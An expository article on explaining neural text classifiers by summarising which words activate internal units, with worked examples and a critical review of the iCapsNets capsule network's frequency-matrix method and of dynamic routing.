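# Explaining text classifiers by counting the words that activate their internal units

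## Text classifiers, their internal units, and summaries made of words

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into a fixed set of classes. It may file news stories by topic, mark reviews as positive or negative, or flag abusive comments. For about a decade, most of the accurate ones have been neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Training produces many numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the network put a document in one class rather than another.

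One way to explain a classifier's answer is to study the parts of the network between the text and the answer. A *unit* is any internal component with a measurable response, and its *activation* is a number measuring how strongly it responds to a given input. Researchers can run many documents through the network and record which words make a unit respond. The most frequent of these words form a *word summary* of the unit, usually a list or a word cloud. If the list begins with "medal", "coach" and "semifinal", a reasonable first guess is that the unit detects sport.

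### From a headline to class scores

AG News is a standard dataset for topic classifiers, with four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) built it from a collection of 496,835 articles from more than 2,000 news sources. The paper kept only the titles and short descriptions of articles in the four largest categories, then randomly drew 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items from each category. One sports item, reprinted as a sample in *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019), reports Michael Phelps's gold medal in the 400 individual medley. A headline-length version might read "Phelps wins gold medal".

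Suppose a very small network with two units, A and B, has to classify that headline. The network's numbers are invented, but *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) and *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) describe the same steps for real networks.

The network first replaces every word with a *word vector*, a list of numbers. Jacovi and colleagues used 50 numbers per word, and 300 is also common. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, so the network can treat "medal" and "trophy" alike even if one was rare in training.

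Next comes the layer of units. Each unit here is a *convolutional filter*, a grid of weights that covers a few words at a time, in this case three. The filter slides along the headline and scores every run of three consecutive words. (A run of n consecutive words is an *n-gram*.) To get the score, it multiplies each number in the word vectors by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then keeps only its highest score, or zero if all the scores are negative. With $\mathbf{u}_i$ for the vectors of the n-gram at position $i$ and $\mathbf{f}_j$ for the weights of filter $j$, the activation is

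$$a_j = \max\left(0,\ \max_i \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle\right)$$

If filter A gives 1.1 to "Phelps wins gold" and 3.0 to "wins gold medal", its activation is 3.0. Filter B, which responds more to company news, reaches only 0.5.

The final layer turns these two activations into four class scores. It has one weight $W_{cj}$ for each pair of class $c$ and unit $j$, and the score of class $c$ is the weighted sum $s_c = \sum_j W_{cj} a_j + b_c$, where $b_c$ is a constant (zero in this example). The *softmax* function then exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities.

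| Class | Weight on A | Weight on B | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Sports | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.75 | 0.84 |
| Business | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.70 | 0.03 |
| Sci/Tech | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.60 | 0.03 |

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) point out in *FIND* that deep text classifiers generally divide this way, into a part that computes unit activations and a part that weighs them. Their own networks had 30 filters. The second part is a table of weights like the one above. It is easy to follow once a reader knows what each unit responds to, but until then a weight of 1.0 on "unit A" is meaningless.

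### Kinds of unit

Convolutional filters are the simplest case because each one points to a single n-gram in the document. A *recurrent neuron* is part of a network that reads the text in order and updates its state after each word or character, so the neuron has a new activation at every step. That activation also depends on the earlier text, so the word where it peaks may not be the word that caused the peak.

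A *capsule* is a unit whose output is a vector instead of a single number, and the vector's length measures how strongly something is present. *iCapsNets* (Wang, Hu and Ji, 2020) uses lower capsules for narrow meanings and one capsule for each class. Phrases about basketball might activate a lower capsule, which then contributes to the sports capsule.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, recomputes each word's vector from the other words in the text at each layer. A *transformer neuron* is a single number in one of those layers. BERT-base, a transformer that many researchers have used for classification, has 768 of them just before its final layer. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note this figure and express some concern about how much work it would take people to inspect them all.

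A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few active features out of many. Each of those features also counts as a unit. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, lists 24,576 for one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Another language model labelled one of them "phrases or words related to politeness or courtesy".

### Explaining one prediction and explaining the model

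A *local explanation* describes why the model classified one document as it did, and a *global explanation* describes how the model behaves across a whole dataset. Wang and colleagues use these terms. Jacovi and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but call the two prediction interpretability and model interpretability.

Most local explanations of text classifiers give each word a score. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example from a corpus of newsgroup posts. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the corpus, 11 of them in posts to an electronics group. When a network assigned one such post to electronics, the explanation method marked "Kolstad" as evidence. A human annotator had not marked it, but the method was probably right that the network relied on the name, since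 it is a useful cue for electronics in this corpus.

That explanation covers one post. Finding out whether the network relies on surnames in general means looking across many documents, which loses detail about any single one. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) pooled word-level explanations over its training data and found that the resulting phrases were typical of the class but often had little to do with the utterance being explained. Pooling separately for each type of utterance gave phrases more relevant to individual predictions. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) treats local and global explanations as the ends of a scale, with "semi-local" explanations of groups of similar inputs in between.

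### The general procedure

Word summaries of units are global explanations made out of local measurements. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run every document in the corpus through the trained classifier.
2. Record the activation of every unit on every document.
3. Divide each activation among the words of the document. The share that goes to a word is its *word credit*.
4. For each unit, add up the credit of each word over all documents.
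5. Rank the words by their totals.
6. Read the top of each list and decide what, if anything, the words have in common.

For the 120,000 training items of AG News and a network with 30 units, step 2 alone produces 3.6 million numbers, but the computation is routine. The difficult choices are in steps 3 and 4. Different ways of crediting words can disagree. For a single layer of convolutional filters, crediting words is simple because the score of an n-gram is exactly the sum of one term per word, as Jacovi and colleagues show.

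The table shows the whole procedure applied to a corpus of four headlines, using the two filters from before. Each cell gives the activation, followed by the words that produced it.

| Headline | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Phelps wins gold medal | 3.0: wins 1.2, medal 1.0, gold 0.8 | 0.5: gold 0.5 |
| Kenyan wins marathon gold | 2.6: wins 1.2, marathon 0.7, gold 0.7 | 0.2: gold 0.2 |
| Google shares hit record | 0.1: record 0.1 | 2.4: shares 1.3, Google 0.7, hit 0.4 |
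| Gold shares fall again | 0.6: gold 0.6 | 1.8: shares 1.3, gold 0.3, fall 0.2 |

Unit A's totals are "wins" 2.4, "gold" 2.1, "medal" 1.0, "marathon" 0.7 and "record" 0.1. Unit B's are "shares" 2.6, "gold" 1.0, "Google" 0.7, "hit" 0.4 and "fall" 0.2. A reader would probably label A "sporting victories" and B "the stock market".

But "gold" comes second on both lists. It occurs in three of the four headlines, so it adds to both units' totals, even through headlines to which unit B barely responds. One remedy, which leaves the network unchanged, is to count each headline only for the unit that responds to it most. Unit B's total for "gold" then drops from 1.0 to 0.3, and the word falls to fourth place, behind "Google" and "hit". The *frequency matrix* of Wang and colleagues' capsule network uses a similar rule, counting how often each unit was the strongest supporter of each predicted class.

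### Summaries of classes and summaries of units

One can also collect words for each class directly, without using the units. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues did this in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021) for a transformer that sorts web pages into eight registers, such as how-to pages, opinion pieces and interactive discussions. They randomly split 38,760 documents into training and validation sets, trained the classifier on the first and computed word scores for its predictions on the second. They kept the 20 highest-scoring words from each correctly classified document and averaged the scores by class. They repeated this 100 times with new splits and kept only the words selected in more than 60% of the runs.

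The repetition matters because a single run can pick out words merely because of an unlucky split or chance in training. A follow-up, *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, found that explanations of individual predictions were prone to noise. The words that passed the filter in 2021 were mostly sensible. The list for interactive discussion began with "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer", and on average 82 of the top 100 words for a register appeared in no other register's top 100. No words passed the filter for the small class of spoken texts, on which the classifier was erratic.

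*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) scored the words in its test documents by their relevance to a class and listed the thirty highest, for both a convolutional network and a simpler classifier. Rönnqvist and colleagues later believed their method was the first to turn explanations of single texts into descriptions of classes, which seems too strong a claim given the earlier work. Their contribution lies more in the repeated training and the filter.

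A class summary and a unit summary give different information, and the toy network shows how they are related. In the Phelps headline, "gold" received 0.8 from unit A, which has a weight of 1.0 for Sports, and 0.5 from unit B, which has a weight of −0.5. Its net contribution to the Sports score is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Adding 1.2 for "wins" and 1.0 for "medal" gives 2.75, the full score in the first table. A class summary is built from net contributions like this 0.55, so it doesn't show that "gold" raises the Sports score through unit A and lowers it through unit B.

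The merged figure is enough to show which words go with Sports, but it is less useful for repairing the classifier. The top word on Rönnqvist and colleagues' list for opinion pieces was "psalms", which looks like an accident of the web pages in the corpus, and the list doesn't show which units respond to it. A unit summary lets one find the unit, look up its weights, and see what else would be lost by switching it off.

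### Why people want them

Researchers most often make these summaries to catch classifiers that get the right answers from irrelevant cues. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues made a word cloud for every filter in networks that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider, which help classify posts from the same newsgroups but are useless elsewhere. In networks that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses' biographies, some filters responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise", which mix the occupation with the person's gender.

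Ordinary accuracy figures can hide such problems because the test documents usually come from the same source as the training documents and contain the same accidental patterns. After crowd workers judged the word clouds for the religion task, the researchers disabled an average of about 14 of the 30 filters. The networks' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the original newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on a separate collection of web pages.

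An odd cue can reflect overlap between classes rather than a plain mistake. In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022), an analyst examined a BERT classifier with 94.79% accuracy on AG News. It confused Business with Sci/Tech more than any other pair. In one misclassified business story, the word "google" pushed the prediction towards Sci/Tech from the earliest layers. Many of these stories were about technology companies and could fit either class, so it is not obvious that anything needs fixing.

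### Early studies

The idea developed between 2014 and 2017. In *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) ranked all the seven-word sequences in their validation and test data by how strongly they activated each of the 288 first-layer filters in a network trained on the sentiment of film reviews. Some filters responded to praise or complaint, as expected, while others responded to "not", "too", or constructions such as "as ... as".

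In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) studied networks that predict text one character at a time. They found individual cells that were active inside quotation marks, and one whose activation started high at the beginning of a line and decayed until the next line break. A list of frequent words would not have shown what that last cell responds to, which is position in the line.

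A year later Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, generalized the procedure for recurrent networks. They ran a corpus of image captions through the network, stored every activation in a table with one row per unit and one column per word position, and sorted each row. The highest activations in one row came from "with broccoli carrots", "bowl with meat" and "salad has broccoli".

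Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, grouped polite and impolite requests by the neuron that each request activated most. Several groups matched strategies that linguists had already described, such as thanking or greeting. Two groups showed new patterns, indefinite pronouns ("am i missing something here?") and emphatic punctuation. When the researchers added both patterns to an older classifier with hand-written features and removed some weaker pronoun features, its accuracy on Wikipedia requests rose from 82.6% to 83.8%. They estimated that the additions and the removals contributed about equally to the gain. The neural network itself scored 85.8%, so the new patterns account for part of its advantage.

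All of these studies ranked or grouped stretches of text and left a reader to say what they had in common. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) also began by retrieving the training sentences with the highest mean activation for each unit. Iacus and Qi (2026) do essentially the same in *ISBC*, although the network is new. They compress the output of a pretrained language model into 16 on-off units, without using class labels, and interpret the units through the documents that switch them on. In AG News, their running example, a typical item switches on about six of the 16.

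## How an interpretable capsule network counts words for each unit

Wang and colleagues designed iCapsNets, a 2020 capsule network, so that its own weights could be used to explain it. One set of weights links positions in the text to lower capsules, and another links lower capsules to classes. The network computes both sets anew for each document. To explain a prediction, a reader follows the largest weights back from the class to a few words. To explain the whole model, the reader repeats this for every document in a test set and counts the capsules and words that come up.

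The design comes from image recognition. In 2017 Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced a network whose lower capsules are meant to detect parts of an object, such as eyes and a nose, and whose higher capsules are meant to detect the whole object, such as a face. Wang and colleagues call the lower capsules of their text network *primary capsules* and the higher ones *class capsules*.

### From words to primary capsules

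The AG News network's vocabulary consists of the 30,794 words that occur more than five times in the training data. Each word has a vector of 332 numbers. Of these, 300 are fixed values from word2vec, a published set of word vectors, and the network learns the other 32. A convolutional layer then turns each run of K consecutive words (K = 3 here) into a *region embedding* $\mathbf{w}_n$, a vector of 256 numbers. Unlike the toy network in the previous section, which kept only the highest score of each filter, iCapsNets keeps a region embedding for every position $n$, and the next layer selects among the positions.

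In that layer, each primary capsule $i$ has a *query* $\mathbf{h}_i$, a vector that the network learns in training and then uses unchanged on every document. Two learned matrices turn each region embedding into a *key*, which the network compares with the query, and a *value*, which carries the content:

$$\mathbf{k}^i_n = \mathbf{W}^k_i \mathbf{w}_n, \qquad \mathbf{v}^i_n = \mathbf{W}^v_i \mathbf{w}_n$$

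The better a key matches the query, the larger the *attention weight* of that position. A softmax over all positions gives the weights, and the capsule is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha^i_n = \frac{\exp\left(\mathbf{h}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}^i_n / \sqrt{d_q}\right)}{\sum_{n'} \exp\left(\mathbf{h}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}^i_{n'} / \sqrt{d_q}\right)}, \qquad \mathbf{pc}_i = \sum_n \alpha^i_n \mathbf{v}^i_n$$

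Here $d_q$ is the number of entries in the query, which is 8 for AG News. A capsule's attention weights add up to 1 over the document, so increasing the weight at one position reduces the weight elsewhere. Each capsule therefore has a most attended phrase in every document, even those unrelated to the meaning it is supposed to detect.

An iCapsNet has the same 32 primary capsules for every document, whatever its length, so one can keep a running total for each capsule across documents. The earlier network in *Investigating Capsule Networks with Dynamic Routing for Text Classification* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2018) creates a new set of primary capsules at every position in the text, so longer documents have more of them.

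For longer texts, Wang and colleagues add a level. The Yahoo! Answers network splits each document into up to 15 sentences of up to 100 words, with K = 5. Each query first assigns weights to the positions within each sentence, then to the sentences themselves. This network also has 32 primary capsules.

### Dynamic routing

The network now has to decide how much each primary capsule should support each class. It first computes a *prediction vector* for every pair of primary capsule $i$ and class $j$:

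$$\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{j|i} = \hat{\mathbf{W}}_j\, \mathbf{pc}_i + \hat{\mathbf{b}}_{ij}$$

All primary capsules share the matrix $\hat{\mathbf{W}}_j$. For AG News this reduces the number of trained values in the layer from 18,432 to 2,560.

*Dynamic routing* then finds the routing weights $\beta_{ij}$ by repeated adjustment. Every pair starts with a score $b_{ij}$ of zero, and each round has four steps:

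1. Turn the scores of each primary capsule into weights over the classes: $\beta_{ij} = \exp(b_{ij}) / \sum_k \exp(b_{ik})$.
2. Add up the weighted prediction vectors for each class: $\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i \beta_{ij}\, \hat{\mathbf{p}}_{j|i}$.
3. Shorten the result to get the class capsule: $\mathbf{cc}_j = \mathrm{Squash}(\mathbf{s}_j)$.
4. Raise the score of each pair by the agreement between prediction and class capsule: $b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{\mathbf{p}}_{j|i} \cdot \mathbf{cc}_j$.

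The Squash function keeps a vector's direction and brings its length below 1:

$$\mathrm{Squash}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}{1 + \|\mathbf{x}\|^2}\, \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

A vector of length 1 shrinks to length 0.5, and one of length 3 shrinks to 0.9. After the last round, the network predicts the class with the longest capsule. Training penalizes the network when the correct class's capsule is shorter than 0.9 or any other class's capsule is longer than 0.1.

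In an invented example with three primary capsules and two classes, Sports and Business, each prediction vector is a single number. All the weights are 0.5 in the first round, so the sum for Sports is 0.5 × (3 + 1 + 1) = 2.5 and the sum for Business is 0.5 × (2 − 2 + 2) = 1. Squashing turns these sums into 0.86 and 0.5. Capsule 1's score for Sports then rises by 3 × 0.86 ≈ 2.59 and its score for Business by 2 × 0.5 = 1, which raises its Sports weight to 0.83 in the second round.

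| | Prediction for Sports | Prediction for Business | Sports weight, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Capsule 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Capsule 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

After three rounds, the number Wang and colleagues use in their illustration, the Sports capsule has length 0.95 and the Business capsule 0.59, so the network predicts Sports. In each row, any weight not assigned to Sports goes to Business.

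### Building the frequency matrix

The frequency matrix has one row per class and one column per primary capsule, and every cell starts at zero. For each test document, let $j$ be the class the network predicts, even if the prediction is wrong. The procedure finds the primary capsule $i$ with the largest routing weight $\beta_{ij}$ to that class and adds 1 to cell $(j, i)$. It then finds the position where capsule $i$ has its largest attention weight and stores the K words there in that cell's list.

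Six invented headlines, with K = 3, show how the table fills up.

| Document | Predicted class | Weights of capsules 1, 2, 3 to that class | Words stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phelps wins gold medal | Sports | **0.81**, 0.62, 0.35 | wins, gold, medal |
| Kenyan wins marathon gold | Sports | **0.77**, 0.58, 0.41 | wins, marathon, gold |
| Coach quits after defeat | Sports | 0.49, **0.72**, 0.38 | coach, quits, after |
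| Google shares hit record | Business | 0.30, 0.45, **0.84** | Google, shares, hit |
| Gold shares fall again | Business | 0.37, 0.40, **0.79** | gold, shares, fall |
| Bank shares rise sharply | Business | 0.28, 0.51, **0.88** | bank, shares, rise |

The resulting matrix has the rows (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3):

| | Capsule 1 | Capsule 2 | Capsule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Business | 0 | 0 | 3 |

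Capsule 1's list has "wins" and "gold" twice each, and "medal" and "marathon" once each. Capsule 3's list has "shares" three times and six other words once each, including "gold". Capsule 2's list has "coach", "quits" and "after" once each, so the counts don't distinguish the informative word from the filler. In a real corpus, a capsule that wins for several classes has a list in the cell for each of those classes, and a reader interprets the capsule by reading down its column.

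The method credits only the winning capsule and the words in the chosen phrase. A capsule that loses by 0.01 gets no credit. An AG News item averages 44 words, by Wang and colleagues' count, and contributes at most three of them to the word lists. The 7,600 test items therefore contribute at most 22,800 words, and the 60,000 from Yahoo! Answers at most 300,000. The method also relies on attention weights to identify the words that mattered, a use of attention that other researchers dispute.

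Wang and colleagues use a less strict method to explain single predictions. They take the top two capsules and the top two phrases for each capsule, and treat a word as more important if it occurs in several overlapping phrases.

Two years earlier, Zhao and colleagues had used routing weights to list words for each class instead of each capsule. They simplified their network so that each primary capsule stood for one word, then ranked the words in the Reuters news corpus by the strength of their links to each class. The list for the trade class began with "trade", "Fed", "market", "rate" and "deficit". Their network also had an "orphan" class to absorb background words, and the list for that class began with "the", "and" and "said". iCapsNets has no such class, so a capsule that responds to background words has to spread its weight over the real classes.

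### The reported results

Wang and colleagues drew the frequency matrix for both networks. Both were sparse, with a few large cells and many small ones, but sparsity alone is not evidence that the capsules have distinct meanings. Next to selected columns, they printed a histogram of the counts and the most frequent words, which they presented as the capsule's meaning.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the 32 queries of the AG News network with t-SNE, which maps points from a many-dimensional space onto two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. The points were scattered, and they concluded that the queries capture different meanings within one embedding space.

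This is hard to accept given the formulas. Each capsule has its own key matrix $\mathbf{W}^k_i$, so its query is never compared directly with a region embedding. The product $(\mathbf{W}^k_i)^\top \mathbf{h}_i$ determines the capsule's attention. Rotating a query and its key matrix together would move the query's point in the plot but leave every attention weight unchanged. The distance between two capsules in the plot therefore need not reflect whether they attend to the same words. Plotting the products would have been a better test.

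Wang and colleagues report that iCapsNets are more accurate than all the baselines on four of seven datasets, but the percentages they give show three wins, one tie and three losses.

| Dataset | Best baseline | iCapsNets, short version | iCapsNets, long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, positive or negative | 96.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| Yelp, five ratings | 64.9 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 73.7 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
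| Amazon, positive or negative | 95.7 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Amazon, five ratings | 63.0 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| AG News | 92.8 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| DBPedia | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.9 |

The tie is on the two-class Amazon reviews, where an older character-level network also scored 95.7. The three wins come from taking the better of two versions on each dataset, and neither version wins outright on more than two datasets. The lead on AG News is 0.2 points, or about 15 of 7,600 documents, which is within the sampling error for a test set that size. The baseline scores also come from earlier papers, so the training conditions may differ.

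The weaker claim, that the design loses little accuracy, holds against these baselines. The better version is never more than 0.6 points behind the best of them. However, the baselines are all convolutional, recurrent and word-averaging classifiers from the years before pretrained transformers.

### How much the word lists prove

The evidence for the word lists is weaker than the evidence for accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose which capsules to show, so readers cannot tell whether the others had equally coherent lists. They neither asked people to judge the lists nor switched capsules off to see which predictions changed. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did both for the filters of their convolutional networks.

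The paper also does not compare its word lists with chance, which is a serious gap for this method. Every list in the Sports row comes from documents that the network classified as Sports. Words like "coach" and "season" are common in those documents, so they would appear in the lists even if the capsules had no specialities. A better test would compare a capsule's list with phrases drawn at random from the same documents, or with the lists of other capsules in the same row. A list that differed from both would be good evidence that the capsule has a narrower meaning than the class as a whole.

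### What the largest routing weight measures

The counting rule compares the weights of different capsules for the same class. But step 1 of the routing makes each capsule's weights add up to 1 over the *classes*, and the weights of different capsules for one class have no fixed total. So $\beta_{ij}$ measures how exclusively capsule $i$ supports class $j$, not how much the capsule contributes to that class.

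In the three-capsule example above, the capsule with the largest weight to Sports is not the one that contributes most to the Sports sum. Capsule 2 has the largest weight, 0.98, so it would get the count, but it contributes only 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. Capsule 1 has a slightly smaller weight and contributes 0.96 × 3 = 2.89, about two thirds of the total of 4.29. Capsule 2 has the largest weight because its prediction for Business is −2, which lowers its Business score and leaves almost all of its weight for Sports. The frequency matrix would therefore record the decision under the capsule that predicted most clearly against Business, and that capsule's words would be stored.

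How often this happens in a trained iCapsNet has to be measured. Wang and colleagues argue that a capsule with a large weight to one class is usually active, with a length near 1, and that inactive capsules spread their weight evenly. They are partly right, because scores grow through the products in step 4, so very short prediction vectors cannot produce lopsided weights in three rounds. This protects the count against barely active capsules, but not against cases like capsule 2.

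A direct measure of contribution is available at almost no cost. Because Squash preserves direction, the length of the sum for class $j$ divides exactly among the capsules:

$$\|\mathbf{s}_j\| = \sum_i \beta_{ij}\, \hat{\mathbf{p}}_{j|i} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{s}_j}{\|\mathbf{s}_j\|}$$

Each term is one capsule's share. The procedure could count the capsule with the largest share, which is capsule 1 in the example, and otherwise stay the same.

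### Does dynamic routing do anything?

A more basic objection concerns the routing itself. In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) took five capsule networks for images and replaced the routing in each with link strengths that were either all fixed at the same value or random numbers between 0.8 and 1.2. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the original 2017 routing algorithm reached 88.41% accuracy with three rounds of routing and 86.49% with ten. Equal strengths reached 90.86% and random ones 91.09%. Only one of the five algorithms ever beat both alternatives on that dataset, by a margin smaller than the variation between runs.

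Paik and colleagues also trained networks with routing and removed it only at test time. On another image dataset, this raised the original design's accuracy from 91.11% to 91.39%, so those networks did not depend on the weights that a frequency matrix would count.

They also found that repeated routing pushes weights to extremes. Each round multiplies a capsule's current weight for a class by the exponential of its agreement with that class, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A small lead therefore grows, and the only realistic end point is a weight of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. In the three-capsule example, ten rounds would give capsules 1 and 2 Sports weights above 0.999, and the count would depend on digits after the third decimal place. The problem is milder with three rounds, but the size of a routing weight still partly depends on the chosen number of rounds.

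*The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) gives the objective that the routing algorithm minimizes and proves that the algorithm converges. The proof addresses a worry about stability, but an algorithm can converge reliably to the extreme weights that Paik and colleagues describe.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 architectures and found no sign of the hierarchy of parts and wholes that capsules were designed to form. In one network with five capsule layers, capsules in the middle layers sent their output to fewer than two targets on average, almost regardless of the image. In the fourth layer, 63% of the capsules were dead, meaning their length stayed close to zero for every image. Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023), in *Vanishing Activations*, found the same problems in a range of other leading capsule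 designs. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) had already traced the difficulty of stacking capsule layers to sparse routing weights, which leave very little training signal for the layers below.

Much of this criticism does not apply to iCapsNets, which has a single routing step that leads straight to the classes. Mitterreiter and colleagues found more dynamic routing in that position and attributed it to the class labels, which train the last layer directly. Their finding about the first layer is harder to dismiss. Its capsules were active for every image, so they could not represent parts that appear in only some images. A primary capsule for "basketball" should be inactive for most business stories. Measuring its average length in each class of the test set would show whether it is.

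### Evidence from text

All of those experiments used images. *Text Classification using Capsules* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2018) compared dynamic routing on text with a static version that drops the routing weights and adds up the prediction vectors. Averaged over five runs, the static version was more accurate on five of seven datasets, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points, and less accurate on the other two, by less than 0.1 points.

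Kim and colleagues think the reason is that a document can make its points in almost any order, whereas the eyes, nose and mouth of a face have to be in the right arrangement. To test this, they reworded 100 questions from a question-classification dataset, changing the word order or adding openings such as "can you tell me". With pretrained word vectors, the dynamic version classified 64% of the reworded questions correctly and the static version 87%.

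The main evidence on the other side comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose network scored 82.3% on a set of film reviews with three rounds of routing and 81.4% with one. The difference is about ten reviews in a test set of 1,100. It also depends on their changes to the algorithm, which include the orphan class. With the original routing, which iCapsNets uses, their network scored 81.4% after three rounds, the same as the modified version after one.

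So the case that routing improves text classifiers is weak, though nobody in this exchange tested iCapsNets. Routing may play a larger role there because its capsules share their class matrices, unlike those of Kim and colleagues. Researchers still build capsule networks for text. PeerJ's *Citation sources*, a running list of citing papers, includes a 2026 paper on a capsule network for sentiment analysis.

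A better defence of the frequency matrix is that an explanation should describe the network as it is. If a network uses routing weights, they are part of how it reached its answer, even if another network could manage without them. One of Paik and colleagues' results supports this defence. They classified handwritten digits in two ways, by the class capsule with the largest activation before routing and by the class with the largest total link strength. Both methods were right on 95.75% of the digits, and only one was right on a further 1.75%. Paik and colleagues take this as evidence that routing rarely changes the outcome. It also means that the weights alone identified the digit more than 96% of the time, so they track the decision, at least when added up over all capsules. The experiment did not test whether the single largest weight picks out the right capsule.

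Training an iCapsNet with uniform routing weights would test whether the classifier needs unequal ones. If the uniform network classified as well as the original, the frequency matrix would depend on a component that classification does not require. In the uniform network, every capsule would have a weight of 0.25 to each AG News class, so all 32 would tie and the weights would give no basis for counting words. The capsules' shares of $\|\mathbf{s}_j\|$ would still differ, so a count based on those shares would work for either network.

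## Deciding which words made a unit respond

Summarizing a unit by the words that activate it requires a rule for deciding which words in each document to count. Researchers use six such rules, five of which divide the unit's activation among the document's words. Three of these five use the network's own calculation: the winning n-gram, backward relevance and attention weights. The other two change the text and measure how the activation changes, either by removing one word at a time or by fitting a simple model to many altered copies. The sixth rule counts every word in the documents that activate the unit, without dividing the activation. The rules can give different results even for a four-word sentence.

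### A filter for negated praise

This example uses the sentence "not a good film" and an invented convolutional filter that responds to negated praise. The filter covers three words at a time, and each word's score depends on which of the three slots it occupies. The table gives the relevant scores.

| Word | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1.2 | | |
| a | 0.0 | 0.1 | |
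| good | | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| film | | | 0.4 |

The filter also has a *bias* of −1.2, a constant that it adds to every n-gram's score. So "not a good" scores 1.2 + 0.1 + 1.3 − 1.2 = 1.4, and "a good film" scores 0.0 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.5. Max-pooling keeps only the highest score, so the activation is 1.4. Because of the bias, "not" alone would give an activation of only 0, and "good" alone only 0.1.

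### The winning n-gram

For a filter of this kind, the simplest rule is to credit the n-gram that won the max-pooling:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\, \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle$$

The $\ell$ words starting at position $i^*$ get the whole activation, and all other words get nothing. In the example, "not a good" gets 1.4. This rule takes almost no extra computation, since the network has already found $i^*$. It is also exact at the level of the n-gram, because the activation is the score of those words alone.

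The slot scores then show how much each word contributed to the n-gram's score. In a network that Jacovi and colleagues trained on reviews of electronic products, one filter gave "poorly designed junk" a score of 7.31, of which "poorly" contributed 5.47, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87. They leave out the bias because it is the same for every n-gram and so cannot affect which one scores highest. This is correct for ranking n-grams, but without the bias the slot scores don't add up to the activation. In the earlier example, they add up to 2.6, while the activation is 1.4.

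A more serious weakness is that max-pooling always selects an n-gram, even in a document with nothing for the filter to detect. Jacovi and colleagues call n-grams selected this way *accidental*. To filter them out, they gave each filter a threshold, the lowest value above which the network's prediction matched the filter's favoured class at least 75% of the time, and set every activation below it to zero. On film reviews this removed about 44% of the activations, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its activations, so a word list for it would have consisted almost entirely of accidental n-grams.

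*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) gives examples from misclassified film reviews, using filters one word wide. In "it is also stupider", nearly half of the filters took their maximum from "is". The paper presents this as a failure of max-pooling to find the important words. But crediting "is" may still be correct, since a network that responded weakly to "stupider" might well misclassify the sentence. The example is still a good reason to weight each count by the size of the activation, so that a filter with a low score for every word adds little to the total.

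The rule also becomes less precise in deeper layers. *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data* (Marzban and Crick, 2020) uses a network with two convolutional layers, each five positions wide, and a pooling step between them that halves the length. A filter in the second layer covers 14 words, and the position of its maximum doesn't show which of them made it respond.

### Backward relevance

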